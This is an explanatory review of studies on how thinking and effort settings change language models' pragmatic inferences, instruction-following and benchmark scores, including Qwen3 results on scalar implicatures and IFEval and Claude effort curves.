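If someone says "Some boys play", most listeners conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence is strictly true even if they all play. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of thinking on how often a model draws it. In the main test, the model reads a speaker's sentence about some teenagers and answers whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "not all teenagers" is true. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" is the literal one. For sentences with "or", the pragmatic reading is "not both".

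Switching thinking on made Qwen3-8B more literal. Its share of pragmatic readings fell by 28.2 percentage points for "some" (confidence interval 16.7 to 41.0) and by 36.4 for "or". On a larger set of 300 items per word, both shares fell by 37.7 points, and Qwen3-32B's fell by more than 50. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal on at least one of the two words. GPT-5's pragmatic readings fell by about 20 points between minimal and high effort. But four of the open models became less literal, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pragmatic reading of "some" rose by 8.9 points.

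For claims about a dose-response relationship, in which the effect depends on the amount of thinking, Kou and colleagues relied on capped budgets from 64 to 2,048 tokens rather than on these comparisons. The caps change the amount of thinking but not the model's weights or the template that presents the question to it. A thinking switch also changes the template, and the effort levels of OpenAI's gpt-oss models change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question. A model may have learned to answer differently in each mode, whatever the length of its trace.

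The table shows how Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings changed, in percentage points, compared with no thinking.

| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| 1,024 tokens, no stop phrase | −24.4 | −34.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

With a little thinking, the model interpreted "some" pragmatically much more often, but with more thinking it interpreted the word literally almost every time. Pragmatic readings fell by about 65 points between the 128-token budget and the natural stop. Comparing only thinking off with thinking on would have hidden the initial rise and understated the fall.

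The stop phrase in the table is a sentence about limited time that the software adds when it closes a capped trace. It could push a model towards a quick answer. Leaving it out made little difference at 1,024 tokens, but the phrase may matter more at 128. When the researchers cut natural traces at 128 tokens and added only the marker that ends the reasoning, the pragmatic reading of "some" rose less, from 35.8% with no trace to 52.0%, and it fell to 1.1% by the end of the full traces. The two tests used partly different items, so the phrase may not explain the smaller rise.

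These cut traces are the study's evidence on reasoning of natural length. They are better evidence than a comparison of short traces with long ones because each trace supplies both an early answer and a final one, so differences between runs can't produce the fall. In 67% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", the model gave the pragmatic answer at an early cut and the literal one at the end. That share is somewhat inflated because the researchers checked up to eight cuts per trace and one pragmatic answer was enough. For this model, natural traces and capped budgets show the same pattern. Qwen3-32B's traces showed the later fall but no early rise.

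The size of the effect depends on the question's wording. When the researchers reversed the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings by 22.7 points, from almost zero. Part of the original result may reflect a growing preference for "no". With a three-way question that had no yes or no labels, pragmatic readings still fell by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or".

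### What the preregistered tests found

Kou and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before the main runs, and several predictions failed. One was that more thinking would produce more scalar implicatures, as it would if drawing them took effort. The opposite prediction, that thinking cancels implicatures, held for "some" and "or", but the preregistered measure also included modal verbs. On that measure, Qwen3-14B barely changed (+0.5 points), so they count the prediction as only partly supported. They set the rule behind the count of 30 models before running all 40, but that count is separate from the preregistered test.

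A preregistered regression compared scalar implicatures with inferences that depend on context. In Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, more thinking shifted models away from the pragmatic reading of scalar implicatures, relative to context-dependent inferences. At 32B the effect had the same sign but wasn't significant. The regression measured thinking by the tokens a model used rather than the budget it received. If it used each trace's own token count, the result is again partly confounded by differences between runs, because a trace can finish before reaching its cap.

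The methods also describe forcing the model to think past the point where it would normally stop, and comparing eight natural traces per item sorted by length. The published results cover neither, so they don't show what happens when the model thinks for longer than it would on its own. Sorting traces by length also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because other differences between runs can affect both length and accuracy. The paper nevertheless groups the sorted traces with the capped budgets as changing only the number of thinking tokens.

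### Whether a literal reading is an error

The sentence permits both readings, so a more literal reading is not in itself an error. Kou and colleagues mostly report which reading a model chose instead of scoring it as right or wrong. If the question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" is true, the literal answer is correct. A shift towards literal readings therefore counts as inverse scaling only where the task has a correct answer and the literal reading is wrong.

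Context can determine whether "some" implies "not all". A panel of annotators judged 24 scenarios in which a speaker said "some" when the statement was true of everything. They found it misleading in every scenario where the speaker had checked all the cases, and acceptable in every scenario where the speaker hadn't. If an engineer who has read the whole log says some tests failed, a colleague who takes this literally, as allowing for all of them having failed, has misunderstood. The paper scores the literal answer as wrong in one experiment, which took the model's answer after 128 tokens on questions about what a speaker believes. Taking the answer early raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions from 1.2% to 20.5%, so even the early answers were usually literal.

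On tasks with a clear right answer, thinking mostly helped. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 on one set of indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to a question about fingerprints. But thinking also made the model less inclined to infer another kind of unstated meaning.

### Instructions that thinking helps and hurts

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. With thinking on, the share of prompts on which the models followed every instruction fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and these gains and losses partly offset each other in the averages.

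The gains came on five types of instruction that Senthil Kumar calls "planning". These require keeping track of the whole answer, for example to control its total word count, how often a letter appears, or how many sections are highlighted. The losses came on nine "precision" types, many of which a single stray character can break. They include writing only in capitals, using no commas, ending with an exact phrase, and repeating the prompt word for word.

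Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into groups partly by how the Qwen3 models' results changed, so the sorting itself explains part of the difference between the groups in Qwen3. The fairer test applied the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. With thinking on, their scores rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning instructions and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision instructions, but none of the four models did worse overall.

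Thinking might hurt precision by making the final answer longer, since a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. To control for length, Senthil Kumar compared answers with and without thinking in pairs with similar word counts. The table gives the effect of thinking in percentage points.

| Pairs included | Share kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
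| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Most of the precision loss disappears, which suggests that answer length matters. Senthil Kumar nevertheless calls this a robustness check, not a causal estimate, because the matching drops the pairs in which thinking changed the answer's length most. If thinking turns a short reply without commas into a long one with several, the matching excludes that pair, so the harm in it isn't counted. Answer length is a mediator here, like the shared plan in Wang and Reid's paired traces.

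The matching also changes the mix of models. At the 20% threshold, it kept 36% of the pairs from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which thinking harmed most overall, and 49% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, which thinking harmed least. Part of the smaller loss after matching could come from giving more weight to the larger model, which thinking hardly harmed.

The results above concern the length of the answer, not the length of the reasoning trace. Turning thinking on lowered success on precision instructions and raised it on planning instructions. Among runs with thinking on, however, longer traces went with slightly more success on precision instructions (a correlation of +0.18) and slightly less on planning instructions (−0.10).

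Difficulty could explain the planning result, since models probably reason for longer and fail more often when an instruction gives them more to count. The correlations are weak and pool different prompts and five model sizes, so they are poor evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Turning reasoning on or off doesn't test that effect either, because it compares some reasoning with none.

### Effort curves for newer models

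Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, the model scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two of Anthropic's charts, although max cost more. The charts were for Frontier-Bench v0.1, which tests coding in a terminal, and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index.

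The Decoder also quotes an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, who developed FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalises changes the task didn't require. In Lee's example, Opus 5 fixed a problem at low effort by changing one character, while at xhigh it also rewrote 34 lines around it. If such extra changes account for a lower score, the higher effort setting caused the drop, but the model may not have reasoned less accurately. Lee's example comes from neither of the two benchmarks where Anthropic's charts show the drop, so the explanation may not apply to them.

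Small drops at the top setting can also easily happen by chance. If max and xhigh were equally good, max would score lower on about half of all benchmarks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.0% at low effort on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document. Its score rose to 55.4% at xhigh, then fell to 54.7% at max, a drop less than a tenth the size of the earlier gain.

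On other tasks, accuracy keeps rising up to the highest effort setting. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, went from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max on the harder part of FrontierCode, according to Digital Applied (2026). Lee expected higher effort to lower Opus 5's score on the same benchmark, so unnecessary rewriting doesn't always outweigh the benefit of more reasoning. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every effort setting. But on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than max, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

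Newer Claude models allow fewer of these comparisons. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, so outside researchers can vary the model's effort but can't compare thinking with no thinking. The score table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model's result at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted, so readers can't tell from it whether a lower setting would have done better.
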